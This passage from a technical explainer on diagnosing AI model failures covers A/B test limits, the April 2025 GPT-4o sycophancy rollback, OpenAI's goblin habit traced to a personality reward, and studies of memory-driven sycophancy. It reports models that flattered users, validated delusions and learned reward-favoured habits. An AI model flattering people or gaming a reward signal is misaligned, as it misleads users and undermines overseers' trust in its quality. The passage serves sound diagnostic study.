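Every row except the last shows a doubling in the failure rate, and each tenfold drop in the starting rate requires ten times as many users. With 235,000 people in each group, the test compares about 24 failures with 47, whereas with 10,000 in each it would compare one with two.

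A test that finds no failures can still miss a serious problem. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures among $n$ independent users is $(1-p)^n$. That chance is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so finding no failures rules out only rates above about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week in spring 2025. A week-long test on 10,000 of them that found no failures wouldn't rule out a failure that affected 150,000 people a week. The bound is much weaker for small groups. If only 100 of the 10,000 had a particular setting, the test couldn't rule out a 3% failure rate among people with that setting.

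The calculation also assumes that the company identifies failures without error, but automated classifiers make mistakes. When a failure is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real cases. If the classifier catches every real failure but also flags 10 in every 10,000 users without one, a rise from 1 to 2 failures per 10,000 users looks like a rise from 11 to 12. Detecting that rise takes about 1.8 million users in each group.

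If a company launches every change that shows no statistically significant harm, small, uninformative tests pass more easily. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) instead proposes a rule based on the expected loss from launching. Small tests give noisier estimates, which leave more room for large losses, so under this rule they are more likely to block a harmless change. This gives teams a reason to run larger tests. The company still has to choose which losses to count, and the study suggests a strict version of the rule for measures such as delays and server errors.

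### Spillover between users

The calculations so far assume that one person's version doesn't affect anyone else's results. On Facebook, a person who sees an open comment box is more likely to comment, and that comment may encourage others to join in. Bakshy and colleagues point out that assigning a design by viewer and assigning it by story can therefore give different estimates of its effect.

Coding tools can produce similar spillover. Suppose a new model raises the rate of broken builds from 1% to 2%, but programmers in the control group also work with code from colleagues who have the new model. If the control group's rate rises to 1.4%, the measured difference is 0.6 points instead of 1. The company could assign whole teams to one version, but 10,000 people in teams of ten would provide only 1,000 independent assignments.

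*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) studies how to choose between versions when users influence one another. It concerns guardrails, measures a company doesn't want a change to worsen. One of its methods can abstain from choosing a version, which seems sensible when the spillover between users could be as large as the effect of the change.

### Overlapping experiments

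Large companies run too many tests to give each its own users, so at many companies one person is in numerous tests at once. Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2010), in *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure*, report that Google evaluates almost every change that could affect what users experience.

The main danger is that two tests interact. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* gives an example in which one test makes an advertisement's text red and another makes its background red. Each change may be fine alone, but people who get both can't read the advertisement. Companies can put such tests in the same "layer" so that no user gets both changes, but each test then has fewer users.

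Microsoft looked for interactions between A/B tests in four products by checking every pair of tests that ran on a given day. It found none in three products. In the fourth, it found them in 1 of every 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric, and one change never clearly reversed the other's effect. Microsoft acknowledges that it could have missed weak interactions. The search would also be unlikely to find a combination that harms very few people.

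In the earlier case, new weights and a new configuration each leave the failure rate at 0.1% but together raise it to 2%. If a company tested each change on a random 1% of a million users, each test would include 10,000 people, but only about 100 would get both changes. Each group would have about 12 failures instead of 10, and both changes would pass. If the company then launched both, 20,000 people would have failures instead of 1,000.

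If each change had instead reached half of the users, a quarter would have received both, and each test would have shown a failure rate of 1.05% with the change and 0.1% without it. Lukas Vermeer's *Interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) argues that overlapping tests help companies find conflicts between features, and this example supports that argument. Separate tests would miss the conflict, which would first appear at launch, when everyone gets both changes.

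### Using an old experiment to investigate an incident

A test can provide evidence about a failure it wasn't designed to detect. Suppose a company is testing a shorter system prompt to save money, with 100,000 users in each group, and people start to report garbled tables. Engineers search the stored conversations and find garbled tables for 150 users with the short prompt and 90 with the old one. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 15, so a difference of 60 is strong evidence that the short prompt makes garbled tables more common. The hash assigned these users to groups before anyone knew about the problem, so the comparison is still randomised.

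If both groups had 120 cases, the investigator could be 95% confident that the short prompt caused at most about a quarter of the cases in its own group, and could then concentrate on causes that both groups share. This comparison works only if the company kept the assignment records and can identify the failure equally well in both groups. Experiments can also hinder an investigation, as when two of them hid the Claude Code caching bug.

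Hosseini (2026), in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, describes a tool that LinkedIn uses to re-analyse tests that overlapped. It first sorts people by which tests they actually encountered, then compares versions within each of those groups, and finally averages the differences in proportion to group size. For example, suppose that a prompt test applies to every session and a memory test only to resumed ones, which are 60% of the total. Launching both changes would add 2 points of failure in resumed sessions and 0.2 points in the others. The overall effect is

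$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 1.28 \text{ points}$$

In one LinkedIn case, two experiments appeared to harm the same metrics at the same time. Re-analysis showed that a platform migration was the main cause, so the company didn't have to shut down either experiment. In an audit of about 50 documented uses of the tool, roughly 35% involved debugging.

The averaging fails if one test changes who encounters another. In Hosseini's example of two notification experiments, 96% of one experiment's control group never encountered the other, compared with 79% of its treatment group. A new prompt that makes conversations longer could similarly send more people into a test of how the model summarises long conversations. LinkedIn's tool checks for this and raised a warning in about 4% of the audited analyses.

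### Failures outside the measured outcomes

A randomised test shows the effect of a change only on the outcomes that the company measures, which for conversational products are often forms of engagement. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes an assistant whose developers use live randomised tests as their standard for launch decisions and measure engagement by session. Because each test takes several days and uses up limited traffic, they also built an evaluator to predict the results. Even if it predicted engagement perfectly, the evaluator would miss a harm that doesn't change engagement.

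*SAGE* (2026) shows that usage may barely change even when the content of a service changes a lot. In two live tests of job alerts, a language model judged the relevance of the recommended jobs. One relevance measure, PMR@10, fell by 29% and 51%, while the number of daily users rose by only about 0.1%.

Guardrail metrics can widen the range of outcomes a test measures, but only to those someone thought to include. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* adds that automated judges' scores can drift away from the outcomes they stand in for, so a company needs to keep checking them against live results.

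### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed an A/B test. The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and its evaluations before release generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used ChatGPT.

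OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought this model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI reports that they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, instead reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour specifically warned that it was too sycophantic. It adds that the model was the favourite in A/B tests because users returned more often. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease.

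OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April, monitored the model for two days, and concluded by Sunday that its behaviour was unacceptable. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company patched the system prompt late on Sunday night and began a day-long rollback on Monday. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

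The A/B test may have accurately measured how much people liked the model. People often enjoy agreement, and OpenAI said in its first statement that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its launch evaluations did not include a test for sycophancy. A larger A/B test with the same measures would have estimated more precisely how much people liked the model, and would probably have made the case for launching it even stronger.

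OpenAI's update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test then counted the same kind of ratings as evidence of quality. A model that learned to earn approval through flattery would have done well on both the reward and the test. An independent measure might have been whether the model would agree with two users who told it opposite things.

An A/B test also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Altman and other leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The April update can't have caused those emails. If the earlier model already had some of this tendency, the A/B test could show at most how much the update added to it.

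OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have made the model sycophantic when combined. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This differs from two overlapping tests because OpenAI trained all the changes into one model, and the people in its A/B test received the full combination. To find out which changes mattered, OpenAI would need to train more models with some of the changes left out. It has not published such a comparison.

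The repairs made the timing harder to interpret as well. A drop in complaints between Sunday night and Tuesday could have come from the prompt patch, the return of the old weights, or both. The rollback began only a few hours after the patch, and many users would have been asleep for part of that time. Publicity about the problem could also have changed how people used ChatGPT and rated its answers.

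OpenAI could have separated the effects of the two repairs by leaving the old prompt in place for a small random group until the rollback reached them, but this would have exposed those people to the fault for longer. Replaying saved requests through the old and new weights, each with and without the prompt patch, could also separate the effects without exposing anyone.

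## Failures that follow memory, personality or language

A company can assign versions of a model at random, but users normally choose their own personality setting, memory setting and language. Unlike a chip or server region, these attributes also change the text that the model receives. Personality and memory add text to the request, and a different language changes the request itself.

When failures follow memory, personality or language, the fault may lie in the text the model receives, in how the weights respond to that text, or in both. Suppose a chatbot gives a user bad advice about medication only when memory is on. The stored entry may be wrong, perhaps because it lists a drug that the user's father takes, and almost any model would give bad advice based on it. The same advice could also follow from an entry that is correct but irrelevant, if training has made the model too agreeable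 whenever its input contains personal details.

Users with different settings also ask for different things. People who choose a playful personality may want more stories and jokes, and people who turn memory off may avoid certain topics. Memory contents differ between users too, because the entries come from their earlier conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT and found an explicit request behind only 4% of them. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed requests worded differently, but ChatGPT seems to create most entries without a request. Someone with many entries about an illness has probably been asking a lot of medical questions, and those may be harder to answer with or without memory.

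### Running the same prompts with the setting on and off

Replaying the same prompts on the same weights, with the setting on and with it off, rules out users' habits as the cause of any difference. Each prompt needs several runs.

A difference shows that the added text matters, but not what it is about the text that matters. An engineer can find out more by adding other kinds of text to the same prompts:

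| Text added to the prompt | What a difference from the row above would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | |
| Neutral text of the same length | Extra length matters by itself |
| Another user's memory | Personal details matter, whoever they describe |
| The user's own memory | The match between the memory and the request matters |

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, used a version of this design to test how one sentence of memory affects which sources a model cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterm elections in the United States. For each question, a search tool returned the same ten articles every time, one of which promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar ran every combination of model, question and memory ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs. He compared each run that included a memory with a run that had no memory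 but the same articles in the same order.

One memory, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk," was a placebo. It had no detectable effect on average, so having a memory was probably not enough by itself to change the citations. A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations.

Another memory was that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It increased citations of the misleading articles by an average of 6.3 points across the six models, but the effect varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such an article in 24% of answers without the memory and 54% with it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 26% to 20%, a change that chance could easily explain. The three OpenAI models never cited one. Every model received the same sentence,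 so it can't have been the whole cause of the increase. The way each model's weights responded to the sentence also mattered. The number of articles each model tends to cite, regardless of memory, may have mattered too, because the OpenAI models cited only about three per answer and the Claude models about seven. Some answers may have cited the misleading articles in order to reject their claims.

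An engineer can also test stored memories one at a time. *ConMem* (2026) uses a language model to compare answers written with and without a particular memory, and to classify the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary or risky. As with prompt lines, removing one memory may not reveal a problem if another contains nearly the same information.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's investigation of its models' frequent mentions of goblins began with users' complaints that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. The company then checked the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. It did not consider this especially alarming at the time.

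The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the engineers looked at which users were getting them. Goblins were concentrated among users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Its system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language. The part OpenAI has published doesn't mention goblins.

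Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The rate ratio is

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

On average, responses using the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly across responses.

It seems unlikely that goblins were more common under Nerdy only because the people who chose it were more interested in them, but the ratio alone can't rule this out. If the setting had no effect and goblins appeared only in answers about fantasy games, Nerdy users would have had to ask about such games at least 78 times as often as everyone else. For example, if 0.5% of other requests concerned fantasy games, at least 39% of Nerdy requests would have had to. The ratio also doesn't show whether the Nerdy prompt would have produced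 goblins with any weights or only with these.

#### From the setting to the reward

The engineers suspected that training was amplifying the habit, because goblins had become more common from one model to the next. They examined reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. With help from Codex, they compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task, so that differences in what users ask would not affect the comparison.

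The reward signal that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that the engineers checked, it tended to give higher scores to answers with creatures in them. That figure measures how consistently the signal favored those answers, not by how much, which OpenAI has not published. Even a small difference in scores can have a large effect if training applies it many times.

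The reward explained why goblins were common with the Nerdy prompt, but they also appeared without it, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present. The engineers therefore tracked mentions over the course of training in samples with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, but invented ones show what this means:

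| Goblin mentions per 100,000 responses | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 78 | 312 |
| Without it | 1 | 4 |

The ratio between settings is 78 at both times, so an investigator who compared only the settings would miss the fourfold rise. Finding it requires comparing the old and new weights under the same setting.

OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. It said the habit could have grown because the company reuses some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. If the reward favours answers that mention goblins, more of those answers become examples, and the next round of training makes goblins more common still. The engineers found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5,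 along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

#### What happened after OpenAI removed Nerdy

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. If former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions should have dropped by about two-thirds, even though the weights had not changed. Someone who looked only at this drop could have concluded that the Nerdy prompt had been the cause.

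GPT-5.5 provided stronger evidence because it never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had begun to train GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the training data still contained the creature words. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered those words from its training data.

Because the failure was concentrated in one user setting, the engineers could tell which reward to examine, and this led them to a cause in training.

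The evidence for transfer is incomplete, because another reward that favoured creatures everywhere could also have made both rates rise together. OpenAI's audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward stood out from the others. The decisive test would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward, which OpenAI has not reported doing.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran paired training experiments of this kind on a different habit. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or empathy, they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with scores from an AI judge that rewarded the value, then repeated the training with a judge that rewarded the opposite. They measured how often each model endorsed a claim that it should have corrected, using test prompts that didn't mention the judge's instructions. After 1,000 training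 steps, the average was 39.9% for models whose judge had rewarded the value and 36.9% for the others. The rate was higher in the first group for all 20 values.

Supportiveness produced the largest difference, 6 points. No one had asked the judges to reward sycophancy, but their instructions for supportiveness, written by another AI model, favoured answers that validated the user's views. The researchers had chosen these 20 values because they seemed likely to have such an effect, and 20 randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding a pleasant trait can also teach a model another trait, but it does not show how often this happens.

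#### Suppressing a habit with a prompt

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, its staff immediately noticed the model's mentions of goblins, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. The instruction, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. Such an instruction can hide a habit without removing it from the weights. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made a similar argument about the sycophantic GPT-4o in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), suggesting that toggling features can't undo sycophancy once fine-tuning has produced it.

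Suppressing a habit in one app also changes which users are affected. If one app has the instruction and another doesn't, goblins will appear mostly in the second, which may look like the source even though it has added nothing. Outsiders can test the instruction's effect because OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without it. Running the same prompts on GPT-5.5 with and without the instruction would show how much it suppresses the habit, but not where the habit came from.

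### Memory and sycophancy

Memory can supply a model with the user's opinions, which may make it agree with the user too readily. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot their everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

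Each model answered without any context, with a student's conversations, and with a short memory profile that software had extracted from those conversations:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
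| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The researchers suggest that the instruction to personalize the answer, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information about the student. In a commercial product, the memory switch may also turn on more than the memories. An engineer can separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the information by testing the instruction with an empty profile.

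Jain and colleagues also tried conversations that contained no information about any user. These raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the students' conversations may have had part of their effect just by adding text. The Llama figure is less certain because the researchers had to exclude more than half of these conversations, which the model had answered with nonsense.

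Bhattacharjee and colleagues included more of these controls. They gave 14 models 3,298 prompts, each of which tempted the model to agree with a particular fictional person, and varied the text that came before:

| Text before the prompt | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of that person | +7.0 points |
| Profile of someone else | Little change |
| Long series of maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 points |
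| Profile, then the long series | +2.4 points |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |

A profile increased undue agreement only when it described the right person, so its format and length don't explain the effect. Personal conversations, however, increased agreement even when they came from a different fictional person. A matching profile increased agreement in all 14 models, by as little as 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

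The profile also had less effect when many unrelated questions came between it and the prompt. An engineer who tests memory only at the start of a session may therefore overestimate its effect later in a long one.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for using memories where they didn't belong and 97.8% for sycophancy. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, and counted a model as failing if any one of three answers was bad. A model with a 22% chance of failing on each answer would fail at least once in three tries 53% of the time. When the researchers swapped memories at random between questions, the rate of misplaced memory use fell by a factor of 2 to 12, which is good evidence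 that the particular memories were responsible.

OpenAI said that memory worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. This is compatible with these studies, though it seems milder. If memory raised undue agreement by 7 points on prompts that invite it, and 3% of real requests were like that, the rate over all requests would rise by only 0.2 points. The lack of evidence is also not a strong sign of no effect, since OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy at the time.

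### Memory and factual errors

Memory can also make a model worse at rejecting false statements. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memory on 1,700 test questions. On questions containing a false claim that fitted the user's profile, GPT-4o mini without memory scored 81 out of 100 for resisting the claim. With four different memory systems, it scored between 38 and 44. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

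Overall scores fell by 26% to 61%, but this range is harder to interpret because part of the test measures whether a model brings up irrelevant personal details. A model without memory has almost none to bring up, so it gets a near-perfect score on that part almost automatically.

Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems retrieved entries even for unrelated questions. The models also gave the memory more than twice as much attention as the question, adjusted for length. "Attention" here is a number inside the model that determines how strongly it draws on each part of the input at a given step. A high value suggests that the part influenced the answer but doesn't prove it.

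Besides switching memory on and off, testers can usefully vary how much of it a model receives. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that the factual accuracy of three personalized models fell as their prompts included more of the user's history. A steady decline like this is harder to attribute to a single misleading entry, though longer input might cause some of it regardless of content. Testing the models with neutral text of the same lengths would help show whether it does.

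Memory often helps, too. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) reports that relevant memories generally made answers more accurate and kept them on topic. Irrelevant memories brought no clear improvement, but the model often repeated them. Retrieved memories also tended to lower scores for general knowledge. When the researchers read the answers, however, they noticed that memory encouraged more specific claims, which the AI judge rated as riskier, while answers without memory were shorter and vaguer. Some of the apparent increase in errors may therefore come from the model making more claims, which an engineer could check by counting errors per claim instead of per answer.

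Because of these benefits, turning memory off can remove a failure without being a good repair. Pulipaka and colleagues showed models only the memories that were close enough in meaning to the user's question. As they raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, failures from misplaced memories fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the strictest filter had nearly the same effect as having no memory.

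### Failures in one language

When a failure affects only people who write in one language, training is often a good place to look first. The same weights on the same servers usually handle every language, and engineers have little reason to make a load balancer sort requests by language. But a model can learn much more about one language than another. There is far more training text in English than in Welsh, and fewer people can notice mistakes in the Welsh text or rate the model's Welsh answers.

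#### How ratings could turn a model away from a language

Suppose a company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, and speakers of one language give more thumbs-down than others for answers of the same quality. A reward trained on their ratings could then score any answer in that language lower.

Whether this changes the model's behaviour depends on how training uses the scores. In GRPO, the method that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, the model writes several answers to one request, and training compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

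$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

(The full formula adds a tiny number to $\sigma$ so that it is never zero.) Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four equally good answers are all in Welsh and each get a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.7, every $A_i$ is zero and the unfair penalty has no effect. But if one of the four is in English and gets 0.7, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.087. The English answer's $A_i$ is about +1.7 and each Welsh answer's is about −0.6. Over many rounds, the model could learn to answer Welsh requests in English.

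Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's preference for agreeable answers can differ between collections of human feedback. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people on Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote on pairs of answers, preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which collected judgments from people in five countries, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. The answers and instructions differed as well as the people, so this isn't evidence that nationality or language caused the difference. It does suggest that the same training method could produce different behaviour depending on whose ratings it uses.

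#### Other causes to rule out

A failure that seems to involve a language can also come from somewhere other than the main model's training:

| Possible cause | What an investigator should also find |
|---|---|
| Poor or scarce training text | The failure appears through the API and every app, wherever the user lives |
| Ratings used in training | It begins with new weights, and the old weights do better on the same prompts |
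| Speech recognition | Typing the same words avoids it |
| An instruction in the system prompt | It disappears through the API without that instruction |
| A regional server fault | People in the region who write in English have it too |

A language test can't use identical prompts, because translation changes the request. A clumsy translation may make a question harder in any language, so native speakers should check the wording. Engineers can also vary the languages of the question and the answer separately. If a model answers a Welsh question well in English but badly in Welsh, the problem is more likely in writing Welsh than in understanding it. Running all the prompts on the previous weights would show whether the fault is new.

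A language failure can affect users who don't speak that language. In 2024, ChatGPT answered some English speakers in Welsh. According to Business Insider's *ChatGPT appears to be getting confused again*, OpenAI blamed Whisper, the system that converts users' speech to text. A 2022 OpenAI paper had reported that Whisper performed much worse on Welsh than expected, despite having about 9,000 hours of Welsh translation data. Some of that data was English audio that a language-identification system had mislabelled as Welsh. Training on those labels could have made Whisper more likely to classify English speech as Welsh. If so, the failure came from Whisper's training data rather than that of the model that wrote the answers.

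Strange words in an answer may have nothing to do with training. In February 2024, ChatGPT produced nonsensical sequences of words, and OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced them to software that gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips. The stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers and the language switches in Codex also came from faults in choosing tokens. Such faults can affect users writing in any language, whereas a weakness in the model's Welsh should appear mainly when someone uses Welsh.

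## Failures that follow region, product surface or hardware

A user's region, product surface and hardware mostly change which systems handle a request, whereas personality and memory settings change the text that the model receives. An engineer can therefore send the same request many times through two routes, such as two types of chip or two data centres, and compare the answers. If both routes serve the same weights and one gives worse answers, the cause is something along that route.

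Companies can serve different weights on different routes without telling anyone. During a release, one route may still have last week's weights. A hosting company may also quantize the weights, which means storing them at lower precision so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. The quantized weights differ slightly from the ones that training produced. An engineer can compare the weight files on both routes, but a customer usually has to rely on what the company says.

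A fair comparison also requires that the model receive identical text, and product surfaces often add their own. In April 2026, the API was unaffected, which suggested that the problem lay in what Claude Code added around the model, including a system prompt. Chips add no text, so engineers can test them more cleanly, as OpenAI did when it ran evaluations on each type of hardware behind Codex.

### Three faults in Claude in August and September 2025

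Anthropic serves Claude through its own API and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The model runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's TPUs. In late summer 2025, three faults struck different parts of this system, and Anthropic later published who had been exposed to each:

| | Routing error | Output corruption | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
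| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Servers | Those set up for inputs of up to a million tokens | TPU servers for Anthropic's API | TPU servers |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Amazon Bedrock | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests | None | None |
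| Google Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% of requests | None | None |
| Symptom | Worse answers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Most probable token sometimes missing |
| Ended | Fix from 4 September, complete on 18 September | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error sent ordinary short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long ones. On 29 August, a routine change to the load balancer increased the number of misrouted requests, and their share peaked two days later at 20 times the original level. At worst, the error affected about one request in 560 on Bedrock and fewer than one in 250,000 on Vertex AI.

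The compiler bug came to light when Anthropic fixed a rounding problem. Claude's software calculates the probability of each token in a 16-bit format, but the compiler could carry out some steps in a more precise 32-bit format. For example, probabilities of 0.3702 and 0.3709 both round to 0.3711 in the 16-bit format, so two tokens with those probabilities would tie in one step but not in another. If the steps rank different tokens first, the most probable token can be dropped. When Anthropic corrected this, it also removed the old workaround, which exposed the worse fault in the approximate search for the top tokens.

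Anthropic had run its usual benchmarks and released the changes to small canary groups first. The routing error would have been hard to detect with a benchmark, even if the benchmark's questions had gone through the same router as customers' requests. If the wrong servers cut accuracy from 80% to 60%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall score by 0.16 points, and misrouting 16% would lower it by only 3.2. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically shifts the score by about 1.3 points. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hides them from a test that marks only the final answer. The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

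#### How sticky routing concentrated the damage

Because Anthropic's routing was sticky, the error hit fewer users, but hit them harder. Suppose that everyone sends 100 requests, in five conversations of 20, and that the router misdirects 0.8% of all requests:

| | Each request routed separately | Whole conversation stays on one server |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one misrouted request | 55% | 4% |
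| Misrouted requests per affected user | 1 or 2 | About 20 |

The overall failure rate is the same in both columns. In the first, most people occasionally see an odd answer and ignore it. In the second, a few people get bad answers throughout a session, while nearly everyone else truthfully reports that the model is fine. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes, and the company describes the reports it received as confusing and contradictory.

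Stickiness also makes retries misleading. A user who asks again in the same conversation will probably reach the same server and get another poor answer, which makes the model itself look worse. A new conversation is a fairer test because the router chooses a server again. For the same reason, an analyst should count conversations instead of requests when judging how much evidence there is. In the second column, 100,000 requests contain only 5,000 independent routing decisions.

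#### Which comparisons pointed to each fault

Between 25 August and 2 September, someone using Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API could have run into all three faults. An investigator who studied only those users would have struggled to tell the faults apart, but other models and platforms allowed clearer comparisons.

The routing error affected only Sonnet 4, and for almost three weeks in August it was the only one of the three faults that was active. A decline in Sonnet 4 during those weeks, with the other models steady, would have been evidence against a cause in the chips and software that all the models shared. Sonnet 4 customers on Bedrock never had the two TPU faults, so any trouble there in late August had to come from the routing error or from a cause other than the three faults.

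The output corruption, which put stray characters in responses, affected three models at once. Their weights differ, so an investigator would look for something they had in common, such as server software. Customers of Bedrock and Vertex AI didn't get the stray characters, which narrowed the possible causes further. If Vertex AI also served Claude from TPUs, that would point to the setup of Anthropic's own servers rather than the chip, but Anthropic doesn't say which chips each platform used.

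Anthropic first observed the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5, where it was easiest to see because that model had neither of the other faults. The engineers later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there as a precaution, so it remains uncertain whether Sonnet 4 had two faults or three.

Timing was less helpful. Complaints jumped on 29 August, a few days after two releases that had changed how Claude picks tokens, so those releases seemed the obvious cause. The load balancer had also changed that day, but engineers considered the change routine and didn't immediately connect it to the complaints. Rollbacks could also mislead. The rollback on 2 September removed the stray characters, but the routing error still affected Sonnet 4 users, so someone who assumed a single cause might have concluded that the rollback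 had failed.

Anthropic also says that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That can be true even if bad answers were more common at busy hours, because the compiler bug depended on batch size. A link between failures and time of day would therefore not show that the company had lowered quality to save money.

### One open-weight model on many companies' servers

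Outsiders can't choose which of Anthropic's chips processes their requests. They have more control with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that any company can host them. A tester can send the same questions to a dozen hosts, and if all of them use the published weights, any differences in the answers must come from how the hosts run the model.

#### gpt-oss-120b

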